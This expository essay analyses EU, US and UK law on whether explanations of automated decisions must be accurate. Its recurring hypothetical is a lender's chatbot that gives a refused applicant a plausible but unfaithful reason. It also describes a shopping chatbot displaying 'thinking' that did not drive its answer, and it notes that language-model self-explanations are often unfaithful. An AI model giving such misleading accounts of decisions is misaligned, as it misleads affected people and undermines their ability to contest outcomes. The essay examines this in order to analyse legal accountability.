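# Legal duties of accuracy for the explanations AI products give of their own decisions

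## What it means for an AI explanation to be accurate

An AI explanation is a statement to a person of why an AI system produced a particular decision or output. Lenders and employers use AI systems to sort applications, and software can attach a list of reasons to each result. A user can also ask a chatbot why it recommended something and get an answer in fluent prose, and some chatbots display text labelled "thinking" before the answer.

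People act on the explanations AI products give of their decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. A false explanation can defeat all three purposes. Several bodies of law are relevant, including data protection law, AI legislation, credit law and consumer law on misleading statements. In some fields they plainly require explanations to be true, while in others the question is open.

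### A loan refusal in figures

A hypothetical lender's scoring system starts every applicant at 600 points. It adds 2 points for each thousand of income, subtracts 20 for each recent credit application, and subtracts 30 if the applicant has lived at their current address for under a year. It approves applicants who score 620 or more. One applicant has an income of 40 thousand, three recent applications and a new address. This applicant scores 600 + 80 − 60 − 30 = 590 and is refused. A typical approved applicant has an income of 50 thousand, one recent application and at least a year at the same address, and scores 600 + 100 − 20 = 680, which is 90 points higher.

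| Factor | Refused applicant | Typical approved applicant | Points missing | Refused applicant's score if only this factor were typical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 40 thousand (+80) | 50 thousand (+100) | 20 | 610, refused |
| Recent credit applications | three (−60) | one (−20) | 40 | 630, approved |
| Time at address | under a year (−30) | settled (0) | 30 | 620, approved |

The applicant asks the lender's chatbot what went wrong. The chatbot replies: "Your income was too low."

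### The forms an explanation takes

The lender could have answered with a list of reasons, a form with a long history in US credit law. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) explains that official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with an average, either of people who only just passed or of everyone who applied, and reporting the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. The paper adds that it is unclear whether firms actually do this. Compared with the typical approved applicant, this applicant falls furthest short on credit applications, then address, then income. But the order depends on the comparison. If two applications were typical instead of one, the applicant would lose only 20 points on that factor and the new address would head the list, even though the lender's scoring had not changed.

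The lender's formula is short enough that the reasons can be read directly from it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this kind of model self-interpretable, because the model is its own explanation. Many of the best-performing models are too complex for that, so a separate method has to compute the reasons after the decision, producing what is called a "post hoc" (after-the-fact) explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of method. Some delete or replace one piece of the input and measure how much the output changes. Others fit a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the one being explained. Shapley methods estimate what each factor adds, averaged over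 the possible combinations of the other factors.

For a plain sum like the lender's, a Shapley calculation against the typical approved applicant returns exactly the 40, 30 and 20 points in the table, but for a large model it usually returns an estimate. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit decision for which two runs of SHAP, a widely used Shapley method, produce different sets of important factors. The person, data and model are the same in both runs, and only the random numbers inside the explaining software differ.

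A counterfactual states which change in the facts would have changed the decision, without describing how the system works internally. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions, give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and is told that £45,000 would have been enough. Every other fact has to stay the same, and ideally the change is the smallest that would alter the decision. More than one counterfactual can be true. For example, an applicant refused under a scoring system would have got the loan with a settled address, with one recent application instead of three, or with an income of 55,000 (a score of 600 + 110 − 60 − 30 = 620).

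That last one is true, but income is the factor on which this applicant lost the fewest points, and 55 thousand is more than the typical approved applicant earns. There is also no natural way to compare a thousand of income with a credit application, so somebody has to decide which change counts as the smallest. Barocas and colleagues point out that this gives the lender considerable power over what the applicant learns. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that correctly tells a woman she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request, but deliberately withholds the equally true counterfactual that the system would have approved her as a man.

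Barocas and colleagues trace the difference between the two forms to their purposes. Principal reasons are meant to show the applicant which factors dominated the decision, as a justification would, while counterfactuals are meant to help the applicant get a different answer next time. An explanation can serve one purpose well and the other badly, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is accurate before settling what it claims to describe.

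Language models have added two further forms of explanation. In a self-explanation, the model writes an account of its own decision. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its explanations, but chatbots now do this routinely. A reasoning display is text that a product shows users as the model's thinking before its answer, in full or in summary. Researchers call the text behind these displays "chain of thought", the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The fact that this text comes first does not establish that it caused the answer, although readers naturally assume it did. Language models' accounts of themselves are often unfaithful, which *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) linked partly to how developers train them.

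The lender's chatbot fits neither of these forms. Its reply is an after-the-fact explanation given in conversation, not an account of the chatbot's own decision, because it did not score the applicant.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers repeatedly conflated the two and should measure them separately. Most technical papers write "faithfulness" for fidelity, and Phillips and colleagues write "explanation accuracy". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that work on chatbots' factual errors uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether an output sticks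 to what the user supplied.

"Your income was too low" is a very plausible explanation, because people know that lenders look at income and this applicant earns less than most people who get the loan. But it is unfaithful, because income accounts for only 20 of the 90 missing points. A typical income would have raised the score to 610, which is still a refusal. A settled address alone would have raised it to 620, and a typical number of applications alone to 630, both of which are high enough for approval. An applicant who believed the chatbot might spend the year trying to get a pay rise, when staying at the same address would have been enough.

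The fidelity of an explanation has to be judged by what it conveys in context. The chatbot's sentence may well be literally true, as the lender can argue, since income did enter the score, a higher income would have helped, and the applicant would have passed at 55 thousand. But the applicant asked why the lender refused the loan, and the chatbot gave income as the reason without mentioning the two factors that together lowered the score by 70 points. A narrower statement would have been true: "With an income of 55 thousand and everything else the same, you would have been approved."

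Faithfulness also comes in degrees. The least faithful explanation is in an example from Martens and colleagues, where a bank cites "employment stability" although its model does not use that factor at all. The chatbot's reply is more faithful because it names a real factor, though the least important of the three. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict fidelity is probably unattainable for complex models, because any explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They would prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or type of case. That seems right for research, but it is harder to apply in law, where someone must eventually decide whether a particular statement is acceptable, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not specify where "sufficiently faithful" begins.

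Reading an explanation carefully does not show whether it is faithful, meaning whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge this by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached any of its answers. Similarly, a lender cannot show that its chatbot's explanations are faithful by showing that customers were satisfied or even that they made better choices.

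Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst mismatch is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A faithful explanation that sounds odd does less damage, since its oddness may lead people to question it. US credit law already requires accurate reasons, even if they seem odd. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary, a lender must disclose an actual reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

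### Correct decisions and correct data

Fidelity concerns the link between an explanation and a decision, not the quality of the decision. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish explanation accuracy from "decision accuracy". If the refused applicant really would have defaulted, the refusal was correct, but the chatbot's account of it is no less unfaithful. A low default rate on a lender's loans is evidence about its predictions and doesn't show that its explanations are faithful.

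An explanation can also be faithful without making the decision seem sensible, and this kind is often more valuable to the applicant. Suppose an applicant has repaid every debt on time and moved house last month to be near a hospital. A faithful explanation would state that the new address lowered the score by 30 points and that the applicant would have passed without that deduction. This exposes the weakness of the rule, so the applicant can argue about the rule instead of about income. Martens and colleagues make a related distinction between asking why the system denied someone credit and asking why that person is not creditworthy. The chatbot's reply answers the second question instead of the first, because it gives a common-sense view of what makes a borrower risky rather than an account of what the system did.

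Errors in the data can make an explanation faithful to the system but false about the person. Suppose that two of the three recent credit applications on an applicant's file belong to a stranger with the same name. "You have made three recent applications" is then false, although the system did score three. With the correct figure, the applicant would have reached 630 and got the loan. A faithful explanation lets the applicant see the error, which "your income was too low" would hide.

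European data protection law already uses the word "accuracy" for data, so lawyers need to be careful with it here. *Regulation 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". On its face, that principle covers recorded data, such as the number of applications on file. A lender could hold accurate records on every applicant and still give each one a false reason for refusing them.

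### Three legal questions

The legal questions are whether anyone must give an explanation, whether a required explanation must be accurate, and what the consequences are when a firm volunteers a false one.

A duty to give an explanation is separate from a duty to make it accurate. A statute may require a lender to give reasons without specifying how closely they must match the system's workings. Similarly, the first principle in the report by Phillips and colleagues requires only that a system supply evidence or reasons for its output. Wrong reasons could meet this requirement, because correctness is a separate principle. Conversely, the absence of a duty to explain does not by itself permit a false explanation. A shop may have no obligation to explain why its chatbot recommends a vacuum cleaner, but if the chatbot displays its "thinking" to customers, the rules on misleading commercial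 statements may still apply to that rationale.

A single loan could raise all three questions for the refused applicant. The lender might owe a formal notice of reasons, the notice might have to be accurate, and the chatbot's remark might be something no statute required.

### Who may be answerable

An explanation usually passes through more than one firm before a customer reads it. The EU's AI Act distinguishes two of them in its definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Data protection law adds the controller, which decides why and how an organisation processes personal data. Thomas Helbing's *Controller (Article 4(7) GDPR)* describes the controller as the central party bound by the GDPR's obligations.

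In the simplest version of the loan case, a software company sells the scoring system under its own brand and is the provider. The lender is the deployer because it uses the system to decide on applications. It is also the controller because it decides how and why applicants' data is used. One firm can hold all three roles. A lender that commissions its own scoring system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. If the chatbot comes from another company, that company is a second provider, whose product generated the false sentence but played no part in the score.

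The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who asks a consumer chatbot for personal advice is not a deployer. The company that offers the chatbot under its own name is then the obvious candidate to answer for a misleading display of the chatbot's reasoning.

The split between roles matters because the firm that talks to the applicant may not know how the system works. The lender can see a score of 590 and a sentence about income, but the software company holds the formula. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, addresses one version of this problem. It kept the definitions of provider and deployer but set out what happens when another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by putting its own name on it.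 The original provider generally has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. This duty is owed to the new provider and does not give the refused applicant access to the formula.

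## European legislation on explaining automated decisions

Several EU laws require a firm to explain an automated decision or describe the system behind it, but none expressly requires the explanation a person receives to be accurate. The explanation must be "meaningful", "clear", "intelligible" or "comprehensible", which all describe how it seems to the reader. On their own, these terms would allow a plausible but unfaithful explanation as readily as a faithful one. Any requirement of accuracy has to come from what the explanation must be about and what the person is supposed to be able to do with it.

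### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

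The hypothetical lender falls under this article if its software refuses everyone below 620 points, even if a loan officer merely clicks "confirm". Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that the human must have the training and the authority to depart from the system's proposal.

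Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making of this kind, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and set out the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. The applicant receives an Article 13 notice before any decision exists, so the notice can only describe the scoring in general terms, whereas an answer under Article 15 can come after the refusal. Article 12 requires the controller to use plain and intelligible language and normally to answer a request within a month.

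The best textual argument for accuracy is based on the GDPR's words "logic involved". The lender must provide information about the logic its processing actually involves, so a clear description of some other logic is not enough. "Your income was too low" leaves out two of the three factors in the hypothetical lender's formula. But the word "meaningful" allows simplification, since a printout of a large model would be accurate but useless. The GDPR does not specify how much a simplified explanation may omit before it stops describing the logic.

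The fairness and transparency principle in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR covers all processing of personal data, not only fully automated decisions. A lender's chatbot that looks up an applicant's file and makes up a reason for refusing the loan is processing personal data, whether or not the applicant had a right to an explanation. A made-up reason seems neither fair nor transparent. Article 5(2) also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the lender would need evidence that its explanations match its scoring. The lender could argue that an unintended error by a chatbot is not unfair, and the principle is too general to settle the point by itself.

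### Whether an explanation is itself personal data

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR may apply to explanations of decisions as well as to recorded facts, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. The statement "We refused this applicant because of low income" fits that definition once the lender stores it in the applicant's file. If the stored reason is wrong, the applicant could demand its correction under Article 16.

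The Court of Justice gave this argument some support in *Nowak* (2017), decided under the GDPR's predecessor. It held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and it gave a comment that fails to record the examiner's actual evaluation as an example of inaccurate data. A stored reason that fails to record a scoring system's actual evaluation looks very similar. The court also said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and the purpose of a stored reason is to record why the system reached its decision.

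This still extrapolates from an exam script to a scoring model. A lender could argue that the reason describes its software and not the applicant. The principle also does not apply to a general description of the scoring in a privacy notice, because that description contains no one's personal data.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Scholars first argued about whether the GDPR required explanations of individual decisions. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the new regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that no such right existed. They pointed out that only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and recitals guide interpretation without creating duties. The European Parliament had wanted the explanation in the binding text, but the final compromise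 left it in the recital. Wachter and her colleagues also read Articles 13 to 15 as covering only how a system works in general, partly because "envisaged consequences" refers to future decisions.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that general and individual explanations differ so much, since someone who knows a system's logic and the input data can often work out the decision. This is true of the hypothetical lender, because anyone with the formula and the applicant's figures will get 590. The argument applies much less to a large model, whose logic nobody can follow by hand.

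*The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) quoted guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which held that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand its basis. The paper still treated the right to an explanation as disputed under the GDPR, and described Articles 13 to 15 as mainly giving rights to information. The Court of Justice resolved much of the dispute in February 2025, when it read Article 15(1)(h) as a right to an explanation of the individual decision.

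The dispute affects what makes an explanation false. If the lender owed only a general description of its system, it could accurately tell every applicant, "We consider income, recent credit applications and time at address." A duty to explain the individual decision adds another way to be wrong, because "we refused you because of your income" can misstate the reason for that refusal even when the general description is correct.

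### Article 86 of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

The EU's AI Act created an explicit right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner write that the European Parliament added it in 2023, and that neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had contained anything like it. They call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The English text is in *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

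**Who may ask.** Under Article 86, the right belongs to an "affected person", meaning someone who faces a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so the person's own view carries weight. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most commentators think the legal effects must also be negative, so an applicant who got the loan could not demand to know why. Commentators agree that the person has to ask. The request can take any form, including an oral one. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider a deployer already in breach if it has no channel for receiving requests.

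**Whom they may ask.** The deployer owes the explanation. In the loan example that is the lender, not the software company.

The new right applies only to decisions the deployer took "on the basis of the output" of the system. Recital 171 narrows this to decisions that rest mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the phrase must still cover more than Article 22 of the GDPR, since otherwise the new right would add nothing. They would include any use of a system that can substantially influence the result. On that view, a loan officer who genuinely weighs the system's score against other evidence may still have to explain a refusal.

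The right to an explanation covers the high-risk systems in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking, public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. Article 6(3) removes some listed systems from the high-risk category, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions, and commentators disagree about whether this also removes the right to an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that it does if the system falls outside the category at the provider's level, but that a deployer cannot avoid the duty by claiming that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way, because it could then defeat the right at will.

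**What they receive.** The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The lender could explain the system's role by stating that software calculates a score and that applicants who score below 620 are refused. The "main elements" are harder to identify, because a lender might argue that the only element of its decision was the score of 590, and that the factors behind the score belong to the system and not to the decision.

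Recital 171 counts against that reading. Under it, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and "590 is less than 620" gives the applicant almost nothing to contest. Once the factors count as elements, "main" also implies a ranking. "Your income was too low" names only the smallest of the three shortfalls, so it does not state the main elements in any ordinary sense. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider a deployer in breach if it explains late, improperly or not at all. A false explanation should count as improper, although Article 86 is not explicit on this.

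EU law, or national law consistent with it, can restrict the right in Article 86. Dirutigliano and Baldini defend secrecy for systems that select taxpayers for audits or support counter-terrorism work, which are natural candidates for such restrictions. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR generously, so much of Article 86 may be redundant for fully automated decisions.

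Requiring explanations to be clear can make them less faithful to the model. Dirutigliano and Baldini note that models rely on correlations, while people find causal explanations easier to grasp and more satisfying. One of their examples is dog ownership, which researchers have found to correlate negatively with creditworthiness. If a model lowered an applicant's score for owning a dog, the faithful explanation would sound absurd, and a lender trying to be "meaningful" might mention income instead. Errors can also enter at either of the two steps Dirutigliano and Baldini describe, extracting an explanation from the algorithm and then translating it into human terms.

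Douglas (2025) goes further in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*. He argues that after-the-fact methods only approximate complex models and guarantee neither accuracy nor consistency, so a right to explanation is feasible only when a model is simple enough to interpret. He would limit fully automated decisions to such models. The AI Act has no such limit, and his conclusion seems too strong, since an approximation that correctly ranked the applicant's three shortfalls would be good enough for most purposes. But a deployer that chooses a complex model must still give the explanation, and Article 86 does not excuse an error on the ground that the model was hard to explain.

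### "Accuracy" elsewhere in the AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy level in its instructions. Accuracy here refers to the system's outputs, so a credit model that predicts defaults well can satisfy Article 15 even if the lender gives every refused applicant the wrong reason.

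Article 13 comes closer to a duty to explain truthfully. Providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and must supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The Act therefore expressly requires correct information, but the software company owes it to the lender, not the applicant. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Both articles indirectly support accurate explanations, because a loan officer who misunderstands a score is likely to mislead the applicant about it.

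Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make decisions about them or to help make them. This duty is wider than Article 86. As Wendehorst and Dorffner explain, it applies without a request and whether or not the decision seriously affects the person, and many people will learn from the notice that they have something to ask about. But the deployer has to disclose only that it used the system. For people who suspect AI but cannot prove it, Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that if there are objective signs that a deployer used such a system, it should have to give some account of how it reached its decision.

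Article 50 applies to chatbots that are not high-risk. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article also covers the labelling of synthetic content and deepfakes. None of these duties covers the reasons a chatbot gives for its recommendations. A shop's chatbot can identify itself as AI and then display "thinking" that had no influence on which vacuum cleaner it recommended, without breaching Article 50.

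### Fines and compensation under the AI Act

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the articles it lists. The list includes Article 26, so a deployer that fails to tell people about its use of a high-risk system risks such a fine. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 extended the list but did not add Article 86.

Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a breach of Article 86 does carry a penalty. Article 99(1) obliges every member state to provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. These can be fines, warnings or other non-monetary measures, so the penalty for a false explanation may vary from one country to another. They add that if a deployer breaches Articles 26(11) and 86 together, the authority can treat the missing explanation as an aggravating factor.

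The 2026 amendments also gave wider powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against certain firms. The new Article 75c(4) lets it fine breaches of any applicable provision at the Article 99(4) level, including provisions that Article 99(4) does not list. Its authority mainly covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. It covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's group. A model developer that screened job applicants with its own system could therefore be fined €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching Article 86, while any penalty for a bank that bought its scoring software elsewhere would depend on national law.

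Article 99(5) of the Act provides fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the European Union extended this in 2026 to replies to the AI Office. Article 86 has no comparable wording for information given to the person affected. This omission is weak evidence of intent, because the Parliament added Article 86 late in the process and the rest of the Act was not drafted with it in mind, but a lender's lawyer could still argue that it was deliberate.

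Compensation is possible but difficult to obtain. Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing about Austrian law, think an applicant could first demand a proper explanation. To recover further financial loss, the applicant would have to prove that the breach prevented an effective legal challenge to the decision, and that the challenge would have succeeded. Someone who spent a year seeking a pay rise because of the chatbot's answer probably could not prove this if the scoring itself was lawful. Wendehorst and Dorffner recommend that Austria allow compensation for non-material harm more widely.

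### When Article 86 begins to apply

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 86, but they made its starting date uncertain. They postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the technical requirements, and most duties of providers and deployers. For Annex III systems, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and makes no exception for that chapter.

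On a literal reading, then, the right has existed since August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives that date beside the article. Two commentaries support this reading without discussing Article 86 itself. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that everything has been postponed and advises companies to check the date of each obligation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, with certain provisions postponed.

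The drafting also favours the literal reading, because the legislators exempted a single paragraph, Article 6(5), from the postponement and could easily have exempted Article 86 too. The European Union justified the postponement by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, but a lender does not obviously need either to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

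The opposing argument is that Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system", and the systems listed in Annex III become high-risk only through Article 6(2), which belongs to the postponed Section 1. On this view, no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), guidance from the Bavarian business association vbw, comes close to this position by stating that the high-risk duties of providers and deployers generally begin on the new dates. Schoebel's talk *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (March 2026) lists the right to explanation among the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, which would make it natural to treat it like the other duties.

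Postponement also has a practical case. The duty to tell people about the use of a high-risk system and the provider's duty to supply instructions both start in December 2027. If Article 86 applied earlier, applicants might not know they had anything to ask about, and lenders might lack the information to answer.

Article 111(2) may matter more than either argument, because it appears to exempt the private lenders and employers who would otherwise have to comply with Article 86, even if Article 86 is formally in force. For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before Chapter III's application date, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. SRD Rechtsanwälte takes that date to be 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, so every scoring system in use in December 2026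 predates it.

The exemption would also continue after the new date, so a lender that kept the same scoring software unchanged until 2029 could still decline to give an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Article 111(2) makes an exception only for the prohibited practices in Article 5, though a supporter of the literal reading could reply that the recital on this grace period concerns product design and certification, which have little to do with answering an applicant's question. In late 2026 an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

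### Consumer credit, platform work and online platforms

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is more useful to the refused applicant. Member states have had to apply their laws implementing it since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, a consumer can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person took the final decision. This includes the right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

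Article 18 requires the lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. That accuracy requirement applies to the inputs, but the explanation must cover how the processing affected the decision, and the chatbot's reply gets this wrong. The case for an implied duty of accuracy is therefore stronger here than under the GDPR's phrase "logic involved".

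The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Article 11 gives them a right to an explanation, orally or in writing, of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also give them access to a contact person with whom they can clarify the "facts, circumstances and reasons leading to the decision". If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must give a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive. Where a state is late, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

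Of these provisions, this one comes closest to an express duty of accuracy. Reasons "leading to" a decision are the ones that produced it, so the phrase nearly defines a faithful explanation. A platform also cannot adequately substantiate a reason that played no part in the decision. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account because its system flagged an unusual location, but blames late deliveries. Accurate delivery records might make that explanation plausible, but they would not show that lateness led to the closure.

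Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they remove content, reduce its visibility or suspend an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. The statement must include the facts and circumstances the service relied on and any use of automated means. It must also be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and good enough for the user to seek redress. If a spam filter removed a post but the notice cited hate speech, the user would prepare the wrong appeal. "Relied on" therefore probably refers to the actual reason for the decision, as "leading to" does in the rules for platform workers.

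Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than micro and small firms, to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria for determining what users see and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that gave "your interests" as the main criterion when advertising revenue mattered more would describe its system falsely. Article 27 does not entitle users to know why a particular item appeared, and it does not cover shops that sell only their own stock, because they are not online platforms.

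### The pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amendments to Articles 12 and 22 of the GDPR. The 2026 regulation did not include them. The consultancy usd reported that they were still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

The Commission's version of Article 22 would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Its version of Article 12 would let controllers refuse or charge for access requests if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An applicant may want a lender's reasons mainly as evidence for a lawsuit, and Wendehorst and Dorffner expect a claim under Article 86 to be only the first step of a dispute in many cases. If lenders could treat the equivalent request under the GDPR as abuse, some of the people most likely to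 test an explanation would not receive one.

In the table, "implied" means that the required content or purpose supports a duty of accuracy although no express words impose one.

| Provision | Trigger | Required content | Accuracy of the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller obtains data for a fully automated decision | Logic involved, significance and envisaged consequences | Implied |
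| GDPR, Article 15 | Person's request | Same | Implied |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | Processing of personal data | Accurate data | Express for data; arguable for a stored reason |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider supplies a high-risk system | Instructions for the deployer | Express ("correct"), but owed only to the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider supplies a high-risk system | Appropriate system performance | Absent |
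| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Annex III system makes or supports a decision about a person | The fact that the deployer uses it | Absent |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Person interacts with an AI system | The fact that it is AI | Absent |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Request after an adverse decision | System's role and main elements of the decision | Implied; starting date disputed |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Request after an assessment involving automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | Implied |
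| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Automated system takes or supports a decision | Explanation; written reasons for serious measures | Implied, in the strongest terms |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Restriction of content or an account | Facts relied on, grounds and use of automation | Implied |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platform uses a recommender system | Main parameters and their relative importance | Implied, for the general description only |

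## American and British legislation on reasons for automated decisions

US credit law expressly requires accurate reasons, which the EU provisions do not. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its principal reasons. Under the CFPB's official commentary, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rule is older than modern machine learning and makes no exception for it, but it covers only credit. Colorado and California have new rules for employers, landlords and others from 1 January 2027, and the UK rewrote its law on automated decisions in 2025. None of these laws so far requires accuracy as plainly.

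### Where the accuracy rule comes from and how far it binds

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) at first banned only discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and added the duty to give reasons. The Senate committee report on that bill said the duty was meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain refusals, and to help refused applicants learn where they fell short or correct a lender's mistake. One of the committee's examples of a useful reason was short residence in the area, which also counts against applicants in the hypothetical lender's formula.

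A false reason defeats both purposes. A lender that rejected people for their religion could hide this by writing "insufficient income" on every notice, and the applicants would try to fix the wrong problem.

The duty is set out in a statute, a regulation and a commentary. Under the statute, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains the specific reasons for the action the lender took. Regulation B, which implements the statute, requires the principal reasons. A lender cannot satisfy it by citing internal standards or policies, or by stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 590 and needed 620" is therefore not enough in the United States, though a European lender might try to defend it under Article 86 of the AI Act. The word "accurately" appears only in the commentary.

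The commentary is the regulator's interpretation, and a court could in principle read the regulation differently. That seems unlikely to matter much for outright falsehoods, because a factor that played no part in a refusal is not a reason for it on any reading of the statute. The commentary matters more in harder cases, where the factor a lender names did play a part but is the wrong one to give. Lenders still have a strong incentive to follow the commentary, because ECOA protects those who follow an official interpretation in good faith.

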